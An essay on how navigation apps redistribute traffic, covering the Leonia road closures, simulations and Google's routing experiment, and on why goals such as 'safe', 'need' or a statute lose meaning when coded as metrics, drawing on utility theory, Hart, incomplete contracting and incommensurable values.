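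The formula also requires knowing how many people will drive. In the example, the right toll stays at 5 minutes however many extra drivers arrive, but only because the main road never slows down. On real roads, the right toll changes with demand. Paul and colleagues say that authorities often can't observe demand and can't revise tolls frequently. They propose adding a fixed charge at bottlenecks, which they identify from the shape of the network. In their calculations, this brought bottleneck traffic up to 29% closer to the optimum when demand changed, and altered the worst-case total cost by less than 0.25%.

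Towns that can't charge tolls sometimes use speed bumps, which deter drivers by adding time to the trip. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* quotes an article by Jane Macfarlane about neighbourhoods that persuaded their towns to install bumps so that apps would calculate a longer travel time. Bumps that added 5 minutes to the side streets would cut their traffic from 1,000 cars to 500, but every driver would still take 20 minutes and nobody would collect revenue. Residents would gain from the lighter traffic, though they would also have to drive over the bumps.

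France has tried regulating the advice instead. As Bellenguez and colleagues describe it, a 2022 law requires platforms to display pollution levels, and a secondary route must shorten the journey by at least 10%. On a 20-minute trip that is 2 minutes, so an app that followed the rule would stop sending drivers onto the side streets after the 800th. The outcome is the same as with a tolerance of 2 minutes, and it is still worse overall than closing the streets if each car's harm to residents is counted as 6 minutes.

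### Simulated traffic in Los Angeles and Italy

Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, modelled what happens as more drivers use apps. Their slides, *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, describe two kinds of driver on a map of Los Angeles. Drivers with an app take the quickest route, while those without one favour big roads because they know less about small roads and current traffic. The researchers calculated the equilibrium for different shares of app users. Their method first puts everyone on the route that is quickest when the roads are empty, then repeatedly recalculates the travel times and moves some drivers to whichever routes are now quickest.

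In the model, total vehicle miles fell as app use grew. But the share of drivers who spent between 10 and 20 minutes on low-capacity roads rose sharply, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018). The relative increase on these roads was large partly because they had so little traffic to begin with, according to the same passage. The direction of the shift follows almost directly from the assumption that only drivers without an app avoid small roads, so the calculation is more informative about the size of the shift.

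Simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome showed a shift in the opposite direction. In *Navigation Services Amplify Concentration of Traffic and Emissions in Our Cities*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) requested routes from services including Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and simulated cars following them in the morning peak. They raised the share of cars that followed a service from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with ten runs at each step. For the other cars, they multiplied the expected time on each road segment by a random factor, to imitate people's imperfect knowledge, and then chose the quickest route.

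The final version of *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2026) reports that at full adoption the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. Traffic moved onto highways and main arteries, which make up about 6% of the road network. In Milan, these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 10% to 26%.

The effect on total emissions in heavy traffic varied by city. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. In Rome, four services raised emissions once enough cars followed them, including Bing Maps by 9.1% and Google Maps by 2.2%. A route that is fuel-efficient for one car can be much less so when thousands take it. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, had the same pattern of falling benefits as the other services.

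Simpler simulations on a grid of identical streets help explain this. When all cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as more cars took the quickest route. When the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first in the middle of the grid, emissions fell and then levelled off, because the quickest routes all met at the same junctions.

The Los Angeles and Italian results probably differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about drivers without an app. In the Los Angeles model, these drivers keep to big roads, so apps can only spread traffic onto smaller ones. In the Italian model, random factors scatter them across the network, including onto small streets that a real commuter might never choose, and apps then move traffic back onto the arteries. Neither study made the most important comparison, which is with what people would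 actually do without an app.

The Italian simulations are also less suited to detecting sudden detours through residential areas. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic rather than live reports of jams. They couldn't include Waze, which had no public interface for such requests.

### Leonia and other neighbourhoods

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, and drivers had cut through it for decades to avoid the queues. According to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief, Tom Rowe, blamed apps like Waze for an influx of thousands of cars a day, which he had only 18 officers to handle. In January 2018 Leonia banned non-residents from most of its streets during rush hours. The ban covered 60 roads, according to *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018), and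 it calmed the traffic, but local shops complained that they were losing customers.

Waze changed its app to show the closures, and Rowe said in a story that ran in the Butler Eagle that the company had been "extremely helpful and extremely cooperative". The borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance. If he was right, the signs and updated maps kept drivers out without fines. The apps had given no weight to residents' peace and quiet, but they could route around a closed road, which is an ordinary constraint for a route planner.

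Jacqueline Rosa, who drove through Leonia every day on her way home to Edgewater, sued the borough because the ban forced her into the bridge traffic. In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Judge Bariso (2018) recounts declaring the ordinances void that August because they affected a state road and Leonia hadn't obtained the state transportation department's approval. The ruling didn't settle how a town should weigh its residents' comfort against other people's commutes. Leonia passed two revised ordinances in September.

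Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) warn in *Traffic jam by GPS* that Leonia gets so much attention that it can distort people's view of the problem. They screened 3,052 news articles and kept 90 that described separate incidents blamed on navigation technology, 50 of them in the UK and 29 in the US. Fifty-nine mentioned apps diverting traffic onto residential routes or shortcuts, and 21 mentioned heavy goods vehicles on unsuitable roads. Like the news reports of accidents with navigation devices, these counts show what kinds of harm people report, but not how often apps cause it. The researchers also left out stories about cut-through traffic that didn't mention navigation.

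The articles also described attempts to fix the problem. Residents tried six measures themselves, such as reporting fake accidents to an app, and one worked. Governments tried 26, and 19 worked. But Savino told the Swiss National Science Foundation that cars might disappear from one neighbourhood only to "reappear in the next".

Schade suggested telling drivers about a route's effects, so that a lorry driver could choose between speeding through a quiet residential area and spending ten more minutes in a jam. This would help only if enough drivers were willing to lose the time. In the example with 1,000 drivers, some would have to lose 8 minutes to reduce traffic on the side streets to 200 cars.

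### Google's experiment on real roads

Google's engineers have mostly answered concerns about congestion with evidence on speeds and emissions. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut travel time by 6.5% on average and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. In 2026 Google also published results from real traffic. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, acknowledge that navigation products don't yet optimise routes for the whole system and describe a test of a small step towards doing so.

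For six months in ten US cities, Google Maps alternated daily between its usual routing algorithm and a modified one. The researchers had picked about 100 congested road segments in each city. On treatment days, the modified algorithm added a penalty to those segments when comparing routes and directed drivers to alternatives with similar travel times. This changed the advice for fewer than 2% of the trips they observed.

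Speeds on the chosen segments rose by a median of about 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5–1%. Across all the affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak times. These gains were small, but the routing change was also small. The results are much stronger evidence that coordinated advice can reduce congestion than a simulation would be, and because the experiment alternated days across a whole city, they also include the effect on drivers who didn't use the app. Restricting the detours to routes with similar travel times also largely avoided the conflict with trustworthy advice, since few drivers would have gained much by ignoring the advice.

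Alexandre Bayen, who co-authored the Los Angeles model, collaborated on the experiment. He had told Route Fifty (2018) that the problem of apps helping individuals while worsening overall congestion had been "vastly overlooked".

The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over residential streets. Both versions of the algorithm were forms of app routing, so comparing them can't show how much traffic apps had already brought to places like Leonia. The modified version also favored alternatives with similar types of road, which would have made it less likely to swap a highway for a side street. In Atlanta, it moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh write that such coordination can benefit "all road users". They report travel times, speeds, fuel and emissions, but not noise or safety for the people who live along those roads.

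## From words to a formula: where meaning is lost

A planner can take safety into account only if someone turns the word "safe" into something a program can calculate. This takes at least five steps: interpreting the word; choosing what would count as evidence of safety; choosing data; setting units, thresholds and weights; and writing the code. Each step involves a choice, often with more than one reasonable answer.

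### Five steps to a safe route

Suppose a driver asks for a safe route across a town. The avenue runs five kilometres through the centre and takes 15 minutes. The ring road is ten kilometres long and takes 12. The designer of the planner makes these choices:

1. A route is safe if the people in the car are unlikely to get hurt.
2. Past injuries to people in cars are the evidence of how likely that is.
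3. The data are police reports from the last five years.
4. The score is the number of injuries per million trips, and the route with the lowest score wins.
5. The program assigns each crash to the road nearest to the point on the police report.

The reports list 12 injuries in 10 million trips on the avenue and 40 in 20 million on the ring road. The scores are 1.2 and 2.0, so the planner recommends the avenue. Each row of the next table changes one choice and keeps the other four.

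| Step | Alternative | Avenue | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Include pedestrians and cyclists | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Evidence | Count hard braking per 1,000 trips | 90 | 30 |
| Data | Use only the latest year | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Threshold | Accept any score below 2.5, then take the faster route | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Code | Assign a crash at a junction to every road that meets there | 2.1 | 2.0 |

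Each of these changes switches the recommendation to the ring road, and each is defensible. Eighteen pedestrians and cyclists were hurt on the avenue and two on the ring road, and a driver who wants a safe route probably doesn't want to hit anyone either. Injuries are rare enough that 12 in five years could be partly luck, whereas phones can record hard braking on thousands of trips. The ring road got a central barrier a year ago, so most of the older reports describe a more dangerous road than today's.

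The threshold makes sense because the two scores differ by less than one injury in a million trips, which many drivers would accept to save three minutes. But nine more people in cars were hurt at junctions along the avenue, and the program had assigned those crashes to side streets, even though anyone driving down the avenue goes through the same junctions.

Five choices with two options each make 32 possible formulas, and a designer could label any of them "safest route". A driver who sees only the recommendation can't tell which formula produced it. Careful work at a later step also can't make up for an omission at an earlier one. For example, perfect records of injuries to people in cars would still leave out pedestrians.

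Designers don't always take the steps in this order, either. They often start from the data they have, which then determine what the word means. In the London walking study, for example, "quiet" came to mean whatever looked quiet in a photograph.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programmers can interpret even a speed limit very differently, though it should be much easier to translate than "safe" because it already contains a number and a unit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers each independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

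According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students who had two weeks to do the work. They all used the same Toyota Prius driving data and the same list of speed limits, but their instructions differed. One group had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. A third group received a written specification and a spoken briefing on it. A computer scientist and an attorney had checked the specification for accuracy.

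Students who followed the letter of the law often wrote programs that issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since most officers tolerate 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit. Shay and colleagues found that the specification reduced the differences between programs but didn't eliminate them.

Much of the range comes from whether a program treats consecutive readings above the limit as one offence or many, a question lawmakers never had to answer. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, and the car exceeds the limit three times, for 10, 20 and 30 seconds, but never by more than 4 miles per hour. Three programs could all compare these speeds with the limit correctly and still issue different numbers of tickets. One that issues a ticket for each reading above the limit will issue 60, one that issues a ticket for each stretch of speeding will issue three, and one that allows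 5 miles per hour over the limit will issue none.

Applying the law literally rules out the tolerance but doesn't determine whether to issue 60 tickets or three, because a speed limit specifies how fast people may drive, not how to count offences. An officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket, so the question rarely comes up.

The tolerance also turned out to have a practical justification, because the car exceeded the speed limit on hilly stretches even with its cruise control set exactly to it. A programmer has to anticipate this, whereas an officer can take it into account after seeing what happened.

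The same four researchers later develop this point in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), where they argue that legislators wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that enforcers would be lenient and use discretion. If that is right, a program that follows the text exactly enforces a stricter law than the one drivers are used to. Designers can build in some leniency, such as the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that red-light cameras often allow, but someone has to choose the number in advance and apply it to everyone.

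Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that after the experiment, the researchers asked the student programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. The answers suggest that the students could recognise an unwelcome result more easily than they could specify a good one. But some may have disliked automatic tickets of any kind, so the answers don't prove that they thought their own translation was wrong.

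### Fifteen tools for one bankruptcy law

The speed-limit programmers had no legal training, so an obvious remedy is to add someone who has it. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with fifteen teams. Five consisted of one computer scientist, four of two, and six of a computer scientist and a law student. Each team had a few hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that asks people about their debts and tells them whether the excerpt applies.

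The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel, including debts from fraud, child support, alimony, and student loans, unless repaying the student loans would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately. A parent who owes child support must keep paying it, but might still get relief from a student loan.

Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice about all three types of debt. Several teams thought the excerpt let people escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right" but concluded that it was what the text meant. Other teams believed anyone who had ever paid child support couldn't file for bankruptcy at all. Their tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a parent with a student loan would never learn about the hardship exception.

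Adding a law student made little or no difference to these errors. One of the six mixed teams built a correct tool, compared with one of the nine teams without a law student, but there were too few teams to show an advantage either way. The law students said nothing incorrect when they discussed the law directly, and several explained it correctly. The problems mostly arose in the outlines and flowcharts they made for their partners, many of which didn't specify what should happen when someone has more than one type of debt. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud.

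The programmers then treated these documents as final. When one law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team made no further changes. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student kept returning to the meaning of the law, asked what each program file did, and wrote the final instructions as pseudocode, a structured outline with explicit "if" and "else" branches. Two computer scientists built the other correct tool, after disagreeing about the excerpt until one of them looked it up.

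Legal training made a much clearer difference in interpreting the phrase "undue hardship". Most US courts require debtors to prove three things: that they couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made a good-faith effort to repay. Other courts use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six of their tools left users to decide whether they faced undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out, so no student loan could qualify.

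All six mixed teams noticed the ambiguity. One told users to consult a lawyer. The other five drew on the courts' tests but made them stricter, because clear cutoffs are easier to program. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. Another tool asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities. Judges have been more generous, allowing for small pleasures such as watching television or keeping a pet. The law students thus corrected one distortion but introduced another, which consistently worked against debtors.

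The participants didn't recognise the errors in their own tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists would have put their tool on a public advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students would have put theirs online, but none would have let it be used to decide cases. Legal training therefore made people warier of how others might use the tool, even though it hardly improved the advice.

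The errors weren't hard to find, since three types of debt make only eight combinations. Escher and colleagues found them by testing hypothetical debtors with several debts. But a test is useful only if the tester knows the right answer, and most of the people who ran the tests had misread the law.

The participants were students who spent an afternoon on an unfamiliar subject, conditions that Escher and colleagues compare to a legal hackathon or a small nonprofit's project. The researchers warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience, such as the makers of tax software. The failure rate is probably weak evidence about those companies, but meaning could be lost between expert and programmer in the same way wherever one person writes the instructions and another writes the code.

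### Health spending as a measure of need

Commercial software, too, can go wrong even when its code works as planned. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra-care programmes, which were meant for those with the greatest health needs. Since medical records have no entry for need, the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

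The researchers examined the records of 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients at a large hospital. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking its predictions against actual spending would have revealed little wrong. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because Black patients had less access to care.

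To see what difference the target made, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions on the same data:

| Target | Black patients' share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

They also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on data from 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. An index that combined predictions of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

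The paper also reports a larger result from a simulation that didn't change the target. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result shows how far the original selection was from treating equally sick patients equally, but the retrained versions are better evidence of what a hospital could gain from a different formula.

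Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use ideas from the social sciences to explain errors of this kind. They call a concept such as need a construct, which means that people can't observe it directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. The inference always depends on assumptions. Using spending to measure need assumes that people with equal needs receive equally expensive care, and in this case they didn't. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure.

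Validity is different from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give similar results. A program that issues 60 tickets every time it processes the same drive is perfectly reliable, but running it again provides no evidence that 60 is the right number.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several parts, and spending satisfies some of them as a measure of medical need. It has face validity, meaning it looks plausible, because sick people generally cost more to treat. Its convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same concept, is weaker, because Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients at equal spending. Its discriminant validity, the extent to which it avoids measuring other things, is poor because spending partly measures access to care.

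Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measure. A patient who misses out on extra care because of low past spending may keep receiving little care and so keep costing little. The next cost prediction would then also be low, and it would look accurate.

These tests could have exposed the problem before any hospital used the algorithm, because the records already contained the diagnoses needed to compare spending with illness. But the tests can't always determine what should replace spending as the target. Jacobs and Wallach stress that people may disagree about the concept itself, and "need" is a good example. Predicting avoidable costs makes sense for a programme that aims to prevent emergencies, while counting chronic conditions makes sense for one that aims to help the sickest patients, and the two targets select different people.

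### Mistakes and silences

Repairing a bad translation requires knowing whether the translator made a mistake or filled a gap in the text. The teams that tied debts from fraud to student loans made a mistake, because courts agree on how to read that part of the excerpt and a careful person could have looked it up. The student who had to choose between 60 tickets and three was filling a gap, because the wording of the speed limit doesn't say which number is right.

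The safe route example could involve either a mistake in the formula or an ambiguity in the word "safe". Suppose the designer had divided injuries by distance as well as by trips. The avenue would score 0.24 injuries per million kilometres and the ring road 0.20, so the ring road would look safer. Engineers have good reason to compare stretches of road this way, but a driver who takes the ring road has to drive all ten kilometres of it, so dividing by distance is a mistake in a formula for the risk to people in the car over the whole trip. A careful designer would catch it. But the word "safe" alone doesn't specify whether pedestrians count, so the designer can ask the driver or decide on the driver's behalf.

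One project can involve both problems. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes a gap in New South Wales law, which was ambiguous about which transfer of votes is the "last" when several candidates win at the same count. The official specification then described one procedure in prose and another in pseudocode, a contradiction that a careful reader could have noticed. The certified software followed the defective version and changed the result of a real council election. The paper finds a larger gap in Italy, where the electoral law doesn't determine which function to compute. For the 2022 general election, the choice of function affects which candidates win seats.

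Writing a rule in a formal language can expose such gaps. Researchers created Catala, a programming language for statutes, partly for this reason, since a program can't run until someone has resolved the ambiguities in the text. But whoever writes the program may resolve an ambiguity without noticing it. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines numerical rules in European traffic regulations that have unwanted mathematical consequences, and observes that some of these could have gone unnoticed even if the law had been written in pseudocode.

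A vague phrase still rules out some readings. Courts use two tests for "undue hardship", so a team could defend either, but neither supports a definition from disability law or a cut-off at the poverty line. Similarly, "health need" leaves open whether to count chronic conditions or avoidable costs, but it rules out ranking one patient below an equally sick one because the first has had less access to doctors.

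A reviewer who knows the right answers can find mistakes by testing cases, but a gap has no right answer to test against, so someone with authority over the rule has to decide. A contractor who chooses to issue one ticket per speed reading, for example, is in effect setting the penalty for speeding. According to Robohub, the speed-limit results are a reason for caution about outsourcing the coding of laws, because details that look minor can require a decision from someone with rule-making power.

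People with that authority may also decide that the code should depart from a clear rule. *Inside Baseball* (2026) identifies a deliberate departure in baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes. The traditional rule sets the top and bottom of the strike zone by the batter's shoulders, waist and knees, while the automated system uses fixed percentages of the batter's height. A programmer who compared the code with the traditional rule might report the difference as a bug, but should not fix it without asking the league.

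## Can every goal be written as a metric?

More careful work would prevent many errors of translation, but some philosophers, economists and planners argue that certain goals can't become metrics however careful the designer is. That could mean any of three things:

- No suitable function exists. No way of giving each option a number ranks the options as the person or group does.
- A suitable function exists, but nobody can write it down.
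- Someone can write the function down, but can't compute it from the available data.

A metric has to be computable from available data, so a goal can't become one if the data is missing, if people can't say what they want, or if they disagree about it. These problems call for different responses. "Minimise the chance that this trip injures anyone" is easy to write, and better crash records would bring it closer to a metric. Better records won't help a driver who can't say what makes a road pleasant, or three passengers who can't agree on where to go.

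### When preferences fit a utility function

The best argument that suitable functions exist comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. They considered preferences between gambles, which suits route planning because drivers rarely know exactly how a trip will go. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list the four conditions:

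- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same flip between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

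The theorem states that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, like a temperature scale. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

Suppose a trip can take 20, 30 or 60 minutes. We can set a driver's utilities at u(20) = 1 and u(60) = 0, then find u(30) by asking what chance of a 20-minute trip, with 60 minutes otherwise, would be as good as 30 minutes for certain. If the driver says 80%, then u(30) = 0.8. That gamble averages 28 minutes, so this driver will accept two extra minutes on average for certainty, and a planner that minimises average time will sometimes pick the wrong route.

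This method derives the function from the driver's choices between gambles, and the theorem gives no way to derive it from words. Two drivers who both ask for a safe route may choose differently between the same gambles. They would then have different utility functions, and no procedure could derive both from the word "safe". The existence of a function can also be trivial. A function that assigns 1 to the driver's favourite route and 0 to every other route selects the right one, but only someone who already knows the favourite can write it.

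Real people often violate the four conditions. Maier and colleagues cite experiments that found systematic inconsistencies, and conclude that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function and that any approach based purely on maximisation is bound to fail. The experiments are good evidence that no function fits all of a person's choices, but it doesn't follow that maximisation must fail, because a solver whose function misranks some options can still pick a route the driver likes. Bowling and colleagues also point out that people's behaviour is separate from their goals. A driver who notices that their preferences are circular will usually want to correct them.

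### Adding up separate attributes

Asking about gambles soon becomes impractical. If ten features of a route matter and each has five levels, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible outcomes, and each needs its own question. If the designer can instead score each feature separately and add the scores, about 39 questions are enough, with three per feature for its middle levels and nine for the weights.

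Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out when it is legitimate to score each attribute of a goal separately and add the scores in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). For choices without uncertainty, the main condition is mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) defines this to mean that trade-offs among any of the attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. A driver who would spend five extra minutes to see the coast by day, but none after dark, violates this condition because the trade-off between time and scenery depends on daylight.

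Gambles require a stricter condition, additive independence. The lecture notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* test it with 50–50 gambles that differ only in how they combine the levels of each attribute. For example, one gamble gives equal chances of a quick, scenic trip and a slow, dull one, while the other gives equal chances of a quick, dull trip and a slow, scenic one. Both offer a 50% chance of speed and a 50% chance of scenery, so a formula that adds scores must rate them equally. But a driver who wants at least one good thing from every trip will prefer the second gamble.

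A different formula can represent that driver. Let q be 1 for a quick trip and s be 1 for a scenic one, with 0 otherwise, and let

u = 0.7q + 0.7s − 0.4qs

A trip with both qualities scores 1, a trip with one scores 0.7, and a trip with neither scores 0. The all-or-nothing gamble averages 0.5 and the other gamble averages 0.7. In *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, Keeney (1971) derived general expressions that include the additive formula as a special case. So when adding scores gives bad answers, the designer may only have the wrong kind of formula. The lecture notes still recommend the additive form as a first approximation for complex problems.

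### Cases nobody foresaw

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule against vehicles in a park to explain why drafting has limits. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it's less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general words open texture, meaning that they clearly apply to some cases but there will always be others where their application is in doubt.

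H. L. A. Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't write a rule that settles every case. They can't foresee every combination of facts, which supports the claim that nobody can write down the full objective function. They also haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that banned vehicles from a park with cars in mind never weighed the peace of the park against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. Whoever rules on the toy car is partly deciding the council's aim, so no suitable function existed for that case beforehand.

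The best reply is that a metric needn't cover every case. A camera at the park gate could recognise forty common kinds of vehicle and refer anything else to a warden, and the council could add each ruling to the list. This works well if the system can tell when a case is unfamiliar, but a formula that excludes anything with wheels and a motor would exclude electric wheelchairs without referring them to anyone.

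Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objective of an AI system to a contract with a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every situation, and real contracts almost never do. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

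Some of the reasons they give concern writing: people can't think of everything, and drafting takes effort. Others concern data, since a contract can't usefully depend on facts that no court can verify. A garage owner can count completed repairs but can't easily check whether a mechanic was honest about which repairs the car needed. Neither kind of reason shows that no suitable function exists. The example of the peas even suggests that one does, because the example works only if the buyer and seller would agree about the hurricane when asked.

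People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and customs fill the gaps. Someone paid only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, since they could lose money, their job or their reputation if they broke it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will also need to consult such outside norms. They don't think designers can simply write the norms into the objective. Breaking the vase might be fine if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, but not if the patients consider the vase sacred.

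This proposal, offered as a conjecture, only moves the difficulty, because the system then has to predict what other people would consider acceptable. A simpler reply from the same literature is that a designer can plan to revise an objective, just as parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". That seems right for a robot that may encounter any situation, but too pessimistic for a program with a short list of possible inputs and someone to correct it.

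### Goals that take shape during planning

The philosopher Henry Richardson argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that people deliberate about their ends as well as the means to them, often by making a vague end more specific. Someone might plan a relaxing weekend by the sea, find every road there jammed, and only then decide whether the sea or the relaxation matters more. If Richardson is right, no suitable metric exists for such a goal when the solver first runs, because the person hasn't yet formed the preferences it would represent.

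A designer can respond by running the solver more than once. Dantzig did this with his diet, adding limits after he read each menu. He presumably already had a preference against 200 bouillon cubes a day and would have said so if anyone had asked. The weekend traveller may have had no preference until the choice came up. An observer can't tell the two cases apart, because both people reject an answer and change the formula.

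The difference matters more for software that infers goals from past behaviour, because choices people made before they formed a preference contain no evidence of it. Using a solver repeatedly can also influence the user's goal. A traveller who sees only the three fastest routes may settle on speed without considering a route by the sea.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a related argument about public policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called most planning problems "wicked" and listed ten features of such problems. For example, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because each way of describing it already points to a kind of solution. Planners also have no rule for knowing when they are finished, and they have no final test of a solution, because its consequences continue for years. Every attempt counts, because planners can't undo it and start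 again.

The traffic in Leonia fits much of this description. If the problem was the advice from apps, the solution was to change the apps, but if it was too many cars for one bridge, the solution might have been tolls or trains. People who describe the problem differently would score the same plan differently, so no single function suits them all. The endless consequences are instead a data problem, because a town could decide to minimise total harm over thirty years but couldn't compute the total.

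Some problems are more wicked than others, however, and parts of a wicked problem can be manageable. Rittel and Webber were writing about projects such as freeways, which a city can't build temporarily to test their effects, but Google could switch its routing algorithm on alternate days and compare the results. The experiment couldn't determine how much residents' peace is worth, but once a town has decided that, calculating the best number of cars is straightforward.

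### Values with no common exchange rate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's best-known example, a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to.

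Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it supports the claim that no suitable function exists. Such a function would give each career a score, and two scores are either equal or one is larger. If the scores were equal, any improvement to the legal career would put it ahead, and if they differed, one career would have been better from the start. Raz's judgements therefore violate completeness, so no single utility function can represent them.

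Some philosophers reject the judgements. One objection is that the chooser may not know enough about the two careers. John Broome appeals to vagueness, arguing that "better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it's indeterminate which career is better. According to the encyclopedia, his argument depends on a disputed principle with many proposed counterexamples. Others, including Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, argue that the logic of comparative words rules out cases where one option is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

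Ruth Chang accepts the judgements but denies that the options are incomparable. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". One of her examples compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one small improvement could make comparison with Mozart impossible. Parity may explain how people can choose rationally between such options, but a utility function still can't represent it, because comparing two single numbers allows only for better, worse and equal.

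Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* also separates two ideas that are often both called "incommensurable". Options are incomparable if nobody can rank them. In her usage, they are incommensurable if they merely lack a shared unit of measurement. A person may have no unit for comparing a new car with a donation to Oxfam and still be sure the donation is morally better.

Chang thinks the lack of a unit undermines expected utility theory, which she says presupposes one. This objection is probably too strong against von Neumann and Morgenstern, who derived their scale from preferences between gambles instead of assuming it. But their scale measures how strongly someone prefers the donation, which may differ from how much better the donation is.

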